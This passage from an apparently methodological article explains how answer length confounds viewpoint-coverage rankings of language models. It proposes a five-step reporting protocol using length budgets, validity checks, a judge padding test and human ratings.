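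| Fixed response budget | The length of the answers themselves | Covering many reference positions in a given space | When the models can answer again, especially if readers have limited time |
| Perspective density | Nothing directly, because it divides the number of distinct viewpoints by length | Stating many distinct viewpoints in few words, including ones outside the reference list | When the aim is to find out what extra text adds, alongside coverage and validity |

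A fixed response budget is usually the best choice for ranking models, because it measures real answers at the same length. Normalizing takes less work but is less certain. Suppose an evaluator assumed that every model in the invented example gains 0.05 per 100 words. The predicted coverage at 200 words would be 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.40 for C, while the actual figures are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.35. The correction removes C's false lead, but it shows A and B tied when A is actually 0.05 ahead.

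The published results also show that a simple ratio of score to length can reward a model for writing little. The untrained Qwen2.5-3B wrote one paragraph and had the lowest score of all, yet it gets 10.2 per 100 tokens, twice as much as Modular Pluralism's 5.0. The ratios for the trained Qwen2.5-3B (14.3) and GPT-OSS (3.8) seem reasonable.

The choice of method also depends on how much new rating it requires. OvertonBench's participants have already rated one set of answers, and answers at a new length would need new ratings, so the obvious first step is a regression with a length term. Software scored most of Fu and colleagues' comparison, so running every system again at three length budgets would take little work. Perspective density could then show whether the longer answers added viewpoints, repetition or explanation.

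### A reporting protocol

Evaluators who publish a coverage ranking can use five measurements to show how length affects it. Before scoring anything, they should choose the prompts, budgets, judge and main comparison, and give every model the same instructions.

1. Report the distribution of answer lengths for each model, not only the average. The median and the 10th and 90th percentiles, in words, are enough. The count should cover exactly the text that the judge or participants read, with any hidden reasoning or separate list of perspectives reported on its own. Two models can have the same average length and different coverage because of how much their lengths vary. In the earlier six-position example, a model that always writes 8 statements has an expected coverage of 0.69. One that writes 4 statements half of the time and 12 the other half averages 0.64.

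2. Report coverage at the model's usual length and at three or more budgets, such as 100, 200 and 400 words. The models should answer the same questions at every budget, so that the evaluator can calculate an interval for the difference between any two models. Results for different types of questions should appear separately, since a single average would hide a reversal like the one between o4-mini and DeepSeek V3.

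3. Report validity alongside coverage at each budget. If coverage rises with length while validity falls, the model may be listing guesses until some of them match. People should also read a sample of the unmatched viewpoints.

4. Run a padding test on the judge and compare its result with the gap between the models. Suppose one model leads by 0.05 and writes 200 words more, and padding raises the judge's score by 0.03 per 100 words. Padding alone could then account for 0.06, so the evaluator shouldn't claim that the first model covers more.

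5. Check the ranking with people who hold the positions. They should rate answers from every model at two or more lengths, including the models that the judge ranks low. The evaluator should then compare a ranking based only on people with one based only on the judge, without mixing the two. Checking only whether the judge finds most of the top models is too easy a test. The judge in OvertonBench picked five of the top six models out of eight, but a random choice of six would get 4.5 right on average.

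The human check is expensive, and a small team may have to limit it to a few questions. The other four need only software and careful reading. If people can't rate the answers, the evaluator should describe the score as the share of positions that the judge found in the text, and not claim that people who hold those positions would feel represented.

An evaluator could use these measurements to describe the invented models A and C in two sentences: "C's usual answers cover 50% of the reference positions in 400 words, while A's cover 40% in 100 words. When both models write answers of the same length, whether 100, 200 or 400 words, A covers more than C."
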